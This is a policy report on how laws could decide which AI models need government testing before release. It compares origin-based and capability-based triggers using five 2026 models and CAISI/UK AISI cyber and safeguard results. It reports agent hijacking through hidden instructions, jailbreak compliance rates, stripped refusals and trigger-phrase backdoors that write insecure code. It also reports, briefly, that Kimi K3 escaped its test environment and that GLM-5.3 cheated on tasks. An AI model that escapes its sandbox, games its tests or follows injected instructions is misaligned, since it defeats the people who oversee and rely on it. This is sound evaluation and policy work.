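# Origin-Based and Capability-Based Triggers for Mandatory AI Testing Before Release

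## Testing before release, and what a trigger has to do

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its developer releases it to users. A tester might check whether the model can write working attacks on computer systems or whether it will help someone make a pathogen. Developers test their own models, and government bodies also run tests, chiefly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Any law that makes testing compulsory needs a trigger, which is the condition that decides which models must be tested. A model that meets this condition is called a covered model.

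Legislators have four main triggers to choose from. An origin trigger depends on the developer's nationality, ownership or legal jurisdiction. A release-format trigger depends on whether the developer publishes the model for download or keeps it on its own servers. A compute threshold applies once training reaches a set amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. A capability threshold applies once the model reaches a set level of measured ability in a dangerous task.

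As of December 2026, federal testing before release is officially voluntary in the United States. Developers can submit models for review under an executive order of 2 June 2026, and several bills in Congress would make testing mandatory. Some states have their own laws on the most advanced models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists California's SB 53 as in force since January 2026. There is no agreement on what to do about Chinese models that anyone can download.

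### Trigger, test and consequence

A testing rule needs a trigger, a test, and a consequence for failing. The test specifies what the testers measure and what counts as a pass. The consequence could be a delay, a demand for fixes, a limit on who may use the model, or a ban. People often argue about all three parts at once, which causes confusion, because someone can oppose a ban on Chinese models and still want every one of them tested. MacCarthy (2026) takes roughly that position in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He thinks a general ban on downloadable models would be a terrible idea, but that they should go through the same review as other models, and that the review can't be enforced unless the government bans the models that fail.

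Governments have tried testing and consequences separately. CAISI has published five reports on Chinese models since January 2025, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay that proposes testing such models first, writing standards from the results and only then restricting anything. These tests had no legal trigger and carried no automatic penalty. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a consequence without a mandatory testing rule. It ordered Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, citing a possible way around their safeguards, and later reversed the order.

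China has all three parts. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that every generative AI service open to the public must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before deployment, and that the agency can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider. The trigger is public access. More than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. That number is good evidence that a state can use a very broad trigger without stopping its industry, but it is no evidence that the assessments, which partly screen for political content, would identify a model that is good at cyberattacks.

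The harsher the consequence, the more accurate the trigger has to be. Mistakenly covering a harmless model is a nuisance if the rule only imposes a month's wait, but the developer can lose its market if the rule bans covered models until they pass testing.

### Weights, safeguards and ancestry

A language model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's output is good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer's help or knowledge. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Users reach a closed model only through servers that its developer or a partner controls.

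The hardware needed to run an open-weight model is a weaker barrier than it sounds. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-parameter model running on two desktop computers. Just Security points out that no prohibition can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can change it or switch it off for everyone at once.

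Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, which builds a safeguard into the weights, and they add filters and monitoring on their own servers. An open-weight model comes without those filters and monitoring, so Meta gave its downloadable model extra safety training, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Users can also remove the trained refusals, in some cases within minutes by MacCarthy's account. He cites Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus for a pandemic and got an answer. MacCarthy adds that customers can also strip safety features from a closed model if its developer lets them train it further, so open and closed models differ only in degree. Testers have to decide whether to examine a model as its developer ships it or as a hostile user would modify it, and the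 results can be very different.

A derivative model is made by training another model's weights further or altering them in some other way. One method that takes little computing power is merging, which means averaging the weights of two models of the same design. Derivatives can differ greatly from their parents. *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (AkitaOnRails, 2026), written by a software developer, reports the results of giving one programming task to Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and to Nex-N2-Pro, which another group made by training Qwen3.5 further. The original scored 42 out of 100 and the derivative 83. The exact gap means little because it comes from a single task, but it is enough to show that a clean test result for a parent model doesn't establish that its derivatives would also test clean.

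Distillation transfers a model's abilities without copying its weights. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) defines it as training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, though in practice the new model need not be smaller. Making a derivative requires the parent's weights, but a company can distil a closed model using only its answers, collected through an ordinary account. The new model's weights may have no mathematical relation to the original's, so this kind of ancestry is much harder to prove.

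### Five models to try the triggers on

The five models below differ in the features that the four triggers depend on.

| Model | Maker | Release | Format | Ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 16 July 2026; weights on 27 July | Open weights | Moonshot's own; the White House alleges distillation from Claude Fable 5 |
| Composer 2 | Cursor, US | March 2026 | Closed | Derivative of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 |
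| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, US | June 2026 | Closed | Anthropic's own |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta, US | 5 August 2026; weights on 15 October | Closed, then open weights | Meta's own |
| Rio 3.5 Open | City of Rio de Janeiro, Brazil | June 2026 | Open weights | Merge of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Nex-N2-Pro |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model at its launch, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). For eleven days it was available only online. During that time, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that outside developers could not yet inspect or modify it. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, then reported that the weights had been published. The licence in Moonshot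 AI's *Kimi-K3* repository lets anyone modify and redistribute them, though a hosting business with revenue above $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement. K3 came close to the best closed models. On GDPval-AA v2, a benchmark that rates models against one another, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists it at 1686 against 1747 for Claude Fable 5, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also places it very near the frontier.

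The source of that ability is disputed. Reuters (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the top White House technology official, said Moonshot had distilled Fable to build K3. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge and argued that distillation is common practice in both countries, according to a summary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Composer 2 is a coding model from Cursor, an American company that makes programming software. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its engineers started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model of about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. They continued its training on a large body of mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026)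 reported that the Chinese base became known only after the launch, and that a Cursor employee then said it accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining. Customers can use Composer 2 only inside Cursor's product, Data Phoenix notes. US law allows American companies to use Chinese models, according to a CNBC report in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*, although two House committees have written to Cursor about the risks.

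Claude Fable 5 was one of the two models in the Commerce Department's June order. Its ancestry and format are easy to establish, but its capability is hard to measure from outside. Moonshot AI ran Fable on a set of long software tasks to compare it with K3, and on 35% of the tasks Anthropic's safeguards handed the request to a weaker model. Moonshot AI concedes that this may have lowered Fable's score. A tester with an ordinary account measures the model and its safeguards together, and needs the developer's help to test the model separately.

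Muse Spark 1.2 went from being a hosted model to an open-weight one. Meta launched it through its own servers on 5 August 2026 (van Weelie, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*). It planned from the start to publish the weights, and did so ten weeks later under the name Muse Spark Open. The published weights differ slightly from those Meta was serving in August because of extra safety training. Meta says the open version met the release thresholds of its own safety framework.

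The Rio model has the most tangled history. The city's technology agency, IplanRio, at first presented it as its own further training of Qwen3.5. Nex-AGI, the group behind Nex-N2-Pro, objected that the published file was a plain merge of its model with Qwen, and offered a neat piece of arithmetic, which AkitaOnRails sets out. If the Rio weights are a blend with a share $\alpha$ of Nex, then

$$\text{Rio} - \text{Qwen} = \alpha \,(\text{Nex} - \text{Qwen})$$

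and the same $\alpha$ should turn up in every part of the network. Separate training would have pushed the weights in directions of its own. Nex-AGI found values between 0.57 and 0.59 throughout, with a near-perfect fit. It also asked the model 120 questions about its identity without the built-in instruction to answer as Rio, and got the name "Nex" 95 times and "Rio" never. Nex-AGI was an interested party and the blogger did not repeat the analysis, but the city has since conceded the main point. The corrected card, Prefeitura Rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, describes a merge of the two models with distillation from an unnamed stronger one on top, and apologises for having uploaded the merged version by mistake.

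### Why most triggers are proxies

Lawmakers cannot limit mandatory testing to dangerous models, because the test is supposed to find out which models are dangerous. They settle for a proxy, a feature that tends to accompany danger and can be established earlier and at lower cost. Nationality, release format and training computation are all proxies. A capability threshold comes closer, but applying it requires a screening test, which leaves open who must take that test. It also doesn't measure danger directly, since the harm a model can do depends partly on its safeguards and on who can get access to it.

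A trigger based on a proxy can miss a dangerous model, which is a coverage gap, or catch a harmless one, which is a false alarm. If the trigger is a number, such as an amount of computation, lawmakers can raise or lower it to get fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. But they can adjust an origin-based trigger only by adding or removing countries, or by changing the definition of where a model comes from.

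Five questions bring out how well a given trigger does.

1. Does it miss dangerous models? The voluntary federal programme appears to leave out open-weight models altogether, and MacCarthy objects that these misbehave in the same ways as closed ones. He points to reports that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment.

2. Does it catch harmless ones? Each false alarm delays a developer and uses up the time of a small number of skilled testers. Just Security describes CAISI as underfunded even for its present mandate and estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust operation. A trigger as broad as China's would overwhelm an agency of that size, unless the test were very shallow.

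3. Can anyone check it before release? The ancestry of Composer 2 and of the Rio model became public only after launch, and in Rio's case the proof required the published weights. "Release" itself needs a definition, since both Kimi K3 and Muse Spark 1.2 came out twice, first online and then as a download.

4. What does it cost to evade? Merging two large models takes storage, scripts and some testing, a tiny fraction of the cost of training one. If a new name on merged weights is enough to escape a trigger, it will not hold for long against a developer who wants to avoid it. Evasion is expensive when the developer has to give up something it values, such as the model's ability.

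5. Can a government enforce it against a developer abroad? Moonshot is in Beijing and needs nobody's permission in Washington to publish a file. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that banning such models is ultimately impossible, because the weights are freely available on the internet. MacCarthy replies to arguments of this kind that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on the servers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that US law can reach all of these. He grants that it cannot easily reach facilities and customers offshore, and for those he looks to cooperation with China.

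## What counts as a model's origin

A trigger based on origin requires officials to decide where a model comes from, and there are at least six ways to do that. Four look at the developer: its place of incorporation, its headquarters, its owners, and the government that can legally compel it to act. The other two look at the model: the location of the computers that trained it, and its ancestry (whose weights or outputs went into it). As far as the public record shows, all six point to the United States for Claude Fable 5, but they disagree for three of the other test cases.

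Composer 2 is American by any test based on its developer, Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor. But it was built on a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the size of the Chinese share depends on whether one counts parameters or computation. Nearly all of Composer 2's parameters started as Kimi K2.5's, and Cursor added only some layers that speed up its output. The Chinese share of the computation is much smaller. Cursor estimated it at a quarter, which eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported as a share of all the compute behind the final model, while The Decoder reported it as a share of the pretraining.

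Rio 3.5 Open has a Brazilian public agency as its developer and two Chinese parents. Alibaba made one of them, and Gonçalves (2026), in *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*, describes Nex-AGI, which made the other, as a laboratory of an innovation institute in Shanghai. The blend of about 58% Nex and 42% Qwen might suggest that Alibaba's share is 42%. But Nex-N2-Pro itself began as Qwen3.5, so the merge is better written as

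$$\text{Rio} = \text{Qwen} + 0.58\,(\text{Nex} - \text{Qwen})$$

The agency started from Alibaba's weights and moved them 58% of the way towards Nex-AGI's. If the first upload was a plain merge, as Nex-AGI found, Brazil's only contribution to it was choosing that percentage. Part of the corrected version's origin is unknown because the city doesn't name the model it distilled.

Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot, a Beijing company, but was allegedly distilled from an American model. According to Just Security, Michael Kratsios, who made that allegation for the White House, also said that Moonshot had used advanced chips in Thailand. If some of K3's training ran there, the place of training is uncertain too. Distillation is an awkward definition of origin, because used alone it would make K3 partly American and so weaken the case for covering it under a rule aimed at China.

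### The ownership and control test

The United States already has a legal definition of a foreign-controlled developer in the Commerce Department's programme on information and communications technology and services (ICTS), which is based on an executive order of May 2019. The department can block a transaction if the technology comes from someone with certain ties to a "foreign adversary" and the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. When the department issued its rule on connected vehicles in January 2025, the listed adversaries were China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the Maduro regime in Venezuela.

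eCFR's *§ 791.2 Definitions* sets out four kinds of tie, any one of which is enough:

1. The person or company acts on an adversary's orders or under its direction, or on behalf of someone whom the adversary supervises or mostly finances.
2. The person is a citizen or resident of an adversary country and is neither a US citizen nor a US permanent resident. It doesn't matter where they live.
3. The organisation has its headquarters, principal place of business or incorporation in an adversary country.
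4. People or organisations of the first three kinds own or control the organisation, wherever it is. Control can come from a majority of votes, a "dominant minority", board seats, a special share, a contract, or an informal agreement to vote together.

*Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security's connected-vehicles rule, gives examples of how little control is enough for a company to count as Chinese-controlled. In one, a Chinese government fund holds a 1% special share that lets it appoint a director and veto major decisions. In another, Chinese citizens hold three of eight board seats in a company where major decisions need a 75% majority, so their 37.5% of the votes is enough to block those decisions. A Chinese subsidiary of an American company also counts, even if the American company owns all of it, but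 the parent doesn't.

Because these tests are alternatives, a developer that meets any one of them is covered. This produces some odd results. For example, an AI company in London is covered if its founder is a Chinese citizen who keeps most of the shares, even if the founder has no dealings with Beijing. Under the vehicle rule, the citizenship of employees and contractors can't by itself make a product Chinese, but this exception doesn't appear to protect owners.

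The department's powers probably reach downloaded models. The regulations count electronic transmission as importation, and they cover installing, using and hosting software as well as selling it. The underlying statute requires some foreign interest in the property, which the licence may supply for Moonshot's models, since the bureau counts intellectual property licence agreements as a foreign interest. A user in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* quotes a clause of the Kimi K2.5 licence that requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the Kimi name prominently.

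### Naming a company or defining a category

The department has used these powers in two ways that could serve as patterns for AI. In June 2024 it banned the products of one company, Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) describes how Kaspersky sold to Americans through a Massachusetts corporation owned by a British company with headquarters in Moscow. A Swiss subsidiary sold licences online, and Swiss servers stored threat data from North American users. An official going by place of incorporation could have called the supplier American, British, Swiss or Russian. The department looked instead at who could give the company orders. A Russian company held the intellectual property, much of the development happened in Russia, and the founder, chief executive and majority owner was a Russian living there. Kaspersky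 didn't dispute that it was under Russian jurisdiction.

The Kaspersky ban stopped new sales in July 2024 and software updates that September. It also covered successor companies and other firms' products containing Kaspersky code, but exempted purely informational services such as security training.

The connected-vehicles rule bars systems that let a car communicate or drive itself if someone under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction designed, developed, manufactured or supplied them. It names no company. Under the codified version, eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), American manufacturers and importers must certify at least 60 days before the first import or sale that they have investigated their supply chain. The bureau can authorise a barred transaction on conditions such as outside audits. An ICTS rule could therefore serve as a testing rule if the department barred Chinese models by default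 and authorised those that passed.

A single Chinese component makes a whole driving system Chinese under this rule. Manufacturers asked for a minimum share below which Chinese code wouldn't count, and the bureau refused, partly because a company could pad its product with extra code to get under the limit. For AI models, padding would cost more. If the base model took an amount $B$ of computation and the new developer adds $A$, the base's share is

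$$\frac{B}{A+B}$$

In Cursor's case, the base's share of a quarter implies that $A$ is three times $B$. Cursor would have to raise $A$ to nine times $B$ to reduce that share to a tenth. A minimum share is therefore easier to defend for models than for code, although regulators would still depend on the developer's own figures for $A$ and $B$.

Two exceptions in the vehicle rule would matter a great deal if Congress or the department copied the rule for AI. One is for open-source software, but the bureau wrote that a language model labeled open source doesn't qualify unless its developer shares all of its source code and training data. Publishing the weights is therefore not enough. The exception also excludes software that a company has modified for its own product and not shared, which describes Composer 2.

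The other exception is for code from before 17 March 2026, provided that no entity under an adversary's control maintains or alters it afterwards. The bureau said it was concerned about software still actively maintained in China and Russia. Downloaded weights don't change unless their new owner changes them, so an AI rule with the same exception would exempt any Chinese model that predated its cut-off, along with whatever Americans later built from it. Drafters would have to drop the exception and explain the risk differently, because the bureau's reasoning depends on a foreign company's continuing control over the product.

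A third possible trigger is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that it judges to be acting against US national security or foreign policy. The Chinese AI company Zhipu is on it. The list is easy to apply because anyone can look up a name. But it only restricts what Americans may send to Zhipu, through export licences, and leaves them free to use what Zhipu publishes. The coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Zhipu's models, according to Just Security. A testing rule could use the list, but officials chose the names on it for another purpose.

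### The legal-compulsion argument

The case against Kaspersky didn't depend on evidence that its software had harmed anyone in particular. It had three premises:

1. The Russian government can compel the company to cooperate with its intelligence services.
2. The software gives the company privileged access to users' computers and data.
3. The resulting risk is unacceptable however good the software is.

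Just Security suggests that the department could designate Moonshot on similar grounds. This argument is harder to apply to a copy of Moonshot's weights on American hardware with no link to the developer.

The premise about compulsion holds. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a Center for a New American Security report by the same author as the Just Security essay, cites China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and 2023 rules that give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. These laws show what the state can demand, but not that it has ordered a developer to sabotage a model. The Commerce Department doesn't wait for such an order. When a commenter called the dangers of Chinese car parts hypothetical, the bureau agreed that many of them were forward-looking and said it meant to act before anyone exploited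 them.

The Chinese government could make Moonshot alter a model before its weights are published, or alter the next version, but it can't use Moonshot to change copies that Americans already have. Access to the published weights doesn't give the government much either, since everyone who downloads the model has them too.

The comparison with Kaspersky is weak on the premise about access. Antivirus software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and can reach everything on the device. Kaspersky's software also sent suspicious files to the company and received regular updates from it. The department feared that Russia could use these channels to read files, plant malware, or withhold updates from chosen customers. A file of weights on an American server has no such channel to Moonshot.

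Some of the political argument overlooks the difference between sending data to a Chinese server and running a local copy of a Chinese model, from which the original developer collects nothing. In April 2026 two House committees opened an investigation of Anysphere over Composer 2 and of Airbnb over its use of Alibaba's Qwen. In the announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar warned that Chinese AI companies could hand over data they collect from the two firms. That worry is reasonable if a company sends its data to a Chinese server, but it doesn't apply to a local copy, as Just Security acknowledges while arguing for restrictions.

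Hidden behaviour is a better reason for concern. A developer could train a model to write subtly insecure code whenever its input contains a certain phrase, and the American operator may then give that model a lot of access. Composer 2 can edit files, run commands and search the web, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Inspecting the weights is little help, because no particular line of code determines what a neural network does, a problem the bureau raised about self-driving software. But the saboteur would have a harder job than Kaspersky's engineers. They would have to plan everything before release, without knowing who would run the model or for what, and could not correct a mistake afterwards.

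The third premise can support a ban on Chinese models instead of tests. The department wrote that the danger depended on whether Russia could use Kaspersky's products strategically, not on how well they stopped viruses. If Chinese models are dangerous in the same way, no test result could clear one. But if the worry is what a developer has put into the weights, testing can reduce it, though a tester may well miss a behaviour that only a secret phrase triggers. Legal compulsion is therefore a decent reason to test Chinese models for sabotage. It gives no reason to test them, rather than American ones, for skill at cyberattacks or biology, because a model's skill doesn't depend on who can give its developer orders.

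The argument is much stronger for hosted models. During the eleven days when K3 was available only online, its users sent their prompts to Moonshot, a Beijing company that could change the model at any time. An origin trigger could reasonably treat Moonshot's own service and a downloaded copy as different products, even though the weights are the same.

### Moving, renaming and releasing a derivative

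A testing rule based on origin would give developers a reason to look less Chinese. Moving the company is the most expensive way to do it. Kaspersky had Swiss servers and a British parent company, and it offered to change its American operations and staffing. The US Commerce Department rejected the offer because employees in Russia would still have had technical access to the product. A Chinese laboratory that reincorporated in Singapore would face the same difficulty. It would also have to move its headquarters and main business. If its founders remained Chinese citizens, their shares could still bring it under the rule, so they would probably have to give up control for the company to escape it.

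Companies can't avoid the vehicle rule by passing a product through a third country either. In one of the bureau's examples, a communications unit assembled abroad counts as Chinese because it contains a Chinese microcontroller. The bureau also declined to exempt suppliers from allied countries, reasoning that a Chinese company might control them.

Renaming a model is easy. *一夜反转！巴西黑马大模型翻车* (2026), from the technology outlet 快科技, reports that the Rio model, when run without its built-in instruction about its name, recited word for word a background story that Nex-AGI had written for its own model. A similar slip revealed Composer 2's base. The post on Cursor's forum pointed to a model name that users had found in a web address, though The Decoder credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery. A company trying to hide a model's origin would remove such traces. If it also kept the derivative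 closed, outsiders couldn't make the comparison of weights that exposed Rio.

Licensing through an intermediary can also hide a model's origin. The Decoder reported that Cursor licensed Kimi commercially through Fireworks, which helps it serve the model. A regulator who looked only at Cursor's direct supplier could miss Moonshot, Kimi's developer. The Kaspersky ban dealt with this problem by covering resale and "white-label" products, in which one company's software carries another's brand, because buyers of those products are less likely to know where the code came from.

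Cursor and Rio had no testing rule to evade. Their cases show how easily a model's origin gets lost even when nobody is trying very hard to hide it, and a rule would lead some developers to try harder. New derivatives also keep appearing. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Composer 2.5 is based on Kimi K2.5 as well.

JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer and technology investor writing for the Atlantic Council, opposes a ban on Chinese open models and asks how it would treat a Chinese model improved by an American startup, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A rule patterned on the vehicle rule would count both as Chinese, because one Chinese component is enough. That test is clear, but it sets no limit on how small or remote the Chinese contribution can be. A derivative of a derivative of Qwen would still be Chinese after several rounds of American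 training, and so would a model that took a small share of its weights from a Chinese model. A rule could set a minimum share or a maximum number of generations, but developers could then design models to fall just outside those limits.

### The five models under each definition

The table shows whether a trigger aimed at China would cover each model. The last three rows apply the legal patterns: a ban-style order that names Moonshot, a category rule for language models without the exception for old code, and a list that names only Zhipu.

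| Trigger | Kimi K3 | Composer 2 | Rio 3.5 Open | Claude Fable 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation or headquarters | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ownership | Depends on Moonshot's shareholders | No | No | No | No |
| Government that can compel the developer | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Place of training | Uncertain, given the Thai allegation | Base model only, presumably | Parent models only, presumably | Presumably not | Presumably not |
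| Ancestry by weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ancestry by outputs | No; the alleged source is American | Unknown | Unknown; the city doesn't name the source | None alleged | None alleged |
| Order naming Moonshot | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Category rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| List naming only Zhipu | No | No | No | No | No |

Definitions of origin based on the developer are easy to check but cover only K3. A definition based on which model's weights a new model was built from also covers Composer 2 and Rio, but officials could have applied it to Composer 2 before release only if Cursor had told them about its base model or given them access to its weights. It also subjects a Brazilian city government to a rule about China. None of these definitions covers Claude Fable 5, which the Commerce Department considered risky enough to restrict in June 2026.

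## Whether origin predicts risk

An origin trigger makes sense if models from the listed countries are more dangerous than other models, or dangerous in a way that others aren't. For China, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Chinese models have weaker safeguards and security than American ones.
2. They are weaker because they come from China.
3. The weaknesses remain when an American company runs a Chinese model on its own servers or trains it further.
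4. Models made elsewhere don't have these weaknesses.

American officials have come close to making all four claims. When CAISI published its tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". One reaction quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) was that "PRC [People's Republic of China] models are easier to subvert". The tests support the claim about weaker safeguards much better than the other three.

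### What the government tests found

CAISI wrote the last of its five reports on Chinese models jointly with UK AISI.

| Chinese model | Date | American models compared | Cyber ability | Safeguards and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more tasks | Much weaker than the American models |
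| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, gpt-oss | 40% on Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5 | No results |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, against 71% for GPT-5.5 | No results |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | July 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others | 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview | Mixed |
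| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | The American models strongest in cyber tasks | 32% on ExploitBench | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |

The DeepSeek results are the worst for any Chinese developer. CAISI tested how well agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, resist hijacking. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read so that it follows them instead of doing the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. CAISI also sent the models plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's trained refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of these requests,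 and the American models complied with 8%.

Those gaps are far too large to be noise, but they didn't hold for the next Chinese developer whose safeguards CAISI examined. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers picked the best of 31 public hijacking attacks for each model and each kind of scenario, and none of them ever worked on GLM-5.2. An automated system then searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American ones.

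GLM-5.2 also refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. Its refusals seemed to depend on how the request sounded. It never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits but stated no malicious purpose. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models did.

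In the safeguard comparison, CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including any filters their developers run on their own servers, but tested the Chinese models as bare weights, which is how people download them. Some of the measured gap therefore reflects this difference in testing, and the American models might have done worse if they had also been tested as bare weights.

### Cyber ability runs the other way

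All five reports found the Chinese models less capable than the best American ones, which is awkward for a trigger meant to find dangerous models. CAISI puts models on a single scale by treating them like students in an exam. A model of ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta$ with probability

$$p = \sigma(\theta - \delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. In its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave that model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The gap multiplies the odds by

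$$3^{460/200} \approx 12.5$$

so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper American model, got 749 points. A trigger aimed at China would have covered DeepSeek V4 Pro and missed a far more capable model.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, although the lag was closer to two months on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report. The lag may be shorter in cyber tasks. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI has also found the gap between open-weight and closed models in cyber tasks shrinking in 2026.

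Kimi K3 is the only one of this report's five test cases that either institute has publicly examined in detail, and its results fell in the middle.

ExploitBench, a public benchmark, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32% for K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points don't mean much. The gap is more informative for the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved it, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

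The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. The network had no defenders, and tripping an alarm had no consequences. K3 can therefore attack a small, badly defended network on its own once someone has given it access, which is a good reason to test it. Four closed models already publicly available could do the same.

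Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap further. In tests described by Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, the security company Irregular gave the model thirteen attack scenarios based on real incidents. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Zhipu also treated the model as risky. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a deeplearning.ai article, reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated them.

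The Chinese models can still do harm despite their lower ability. CAISI measured the American models' cyber ability with their developers' filters switched off, so members of the public may get much less out of those models than CAISI did. A criminal might get more help from GLM-5.2, which never refused to build an exploit, than from a stronger model that blocks the attempt. But a rule could test filters and refusals directly, without relying on a model's origin.

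### How much comes from being Chinese

Political bias is the trait with the clearest link to China. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that the model's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. Chinese regulators screen models for political content before release, so the cause is fairly clear. But political bias is a poor reason to test a model for cyber or biological danger, and an American company using the model in English would see relatively little of it.

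The bias would matter more if it affected the quality of a model's work. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time in response to ordinary prompts. When the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage was unlikely and suggested that the increase might be an accidental side effect of political training. This is the best evidence for a security risk specific to Chinese models, since few developers elsewhere have reason to train a model to be wary of Tibet. However, the evidence covers only one model, from early 2025, and most of the flawed code would have been flawed even without the mention of Tibet.

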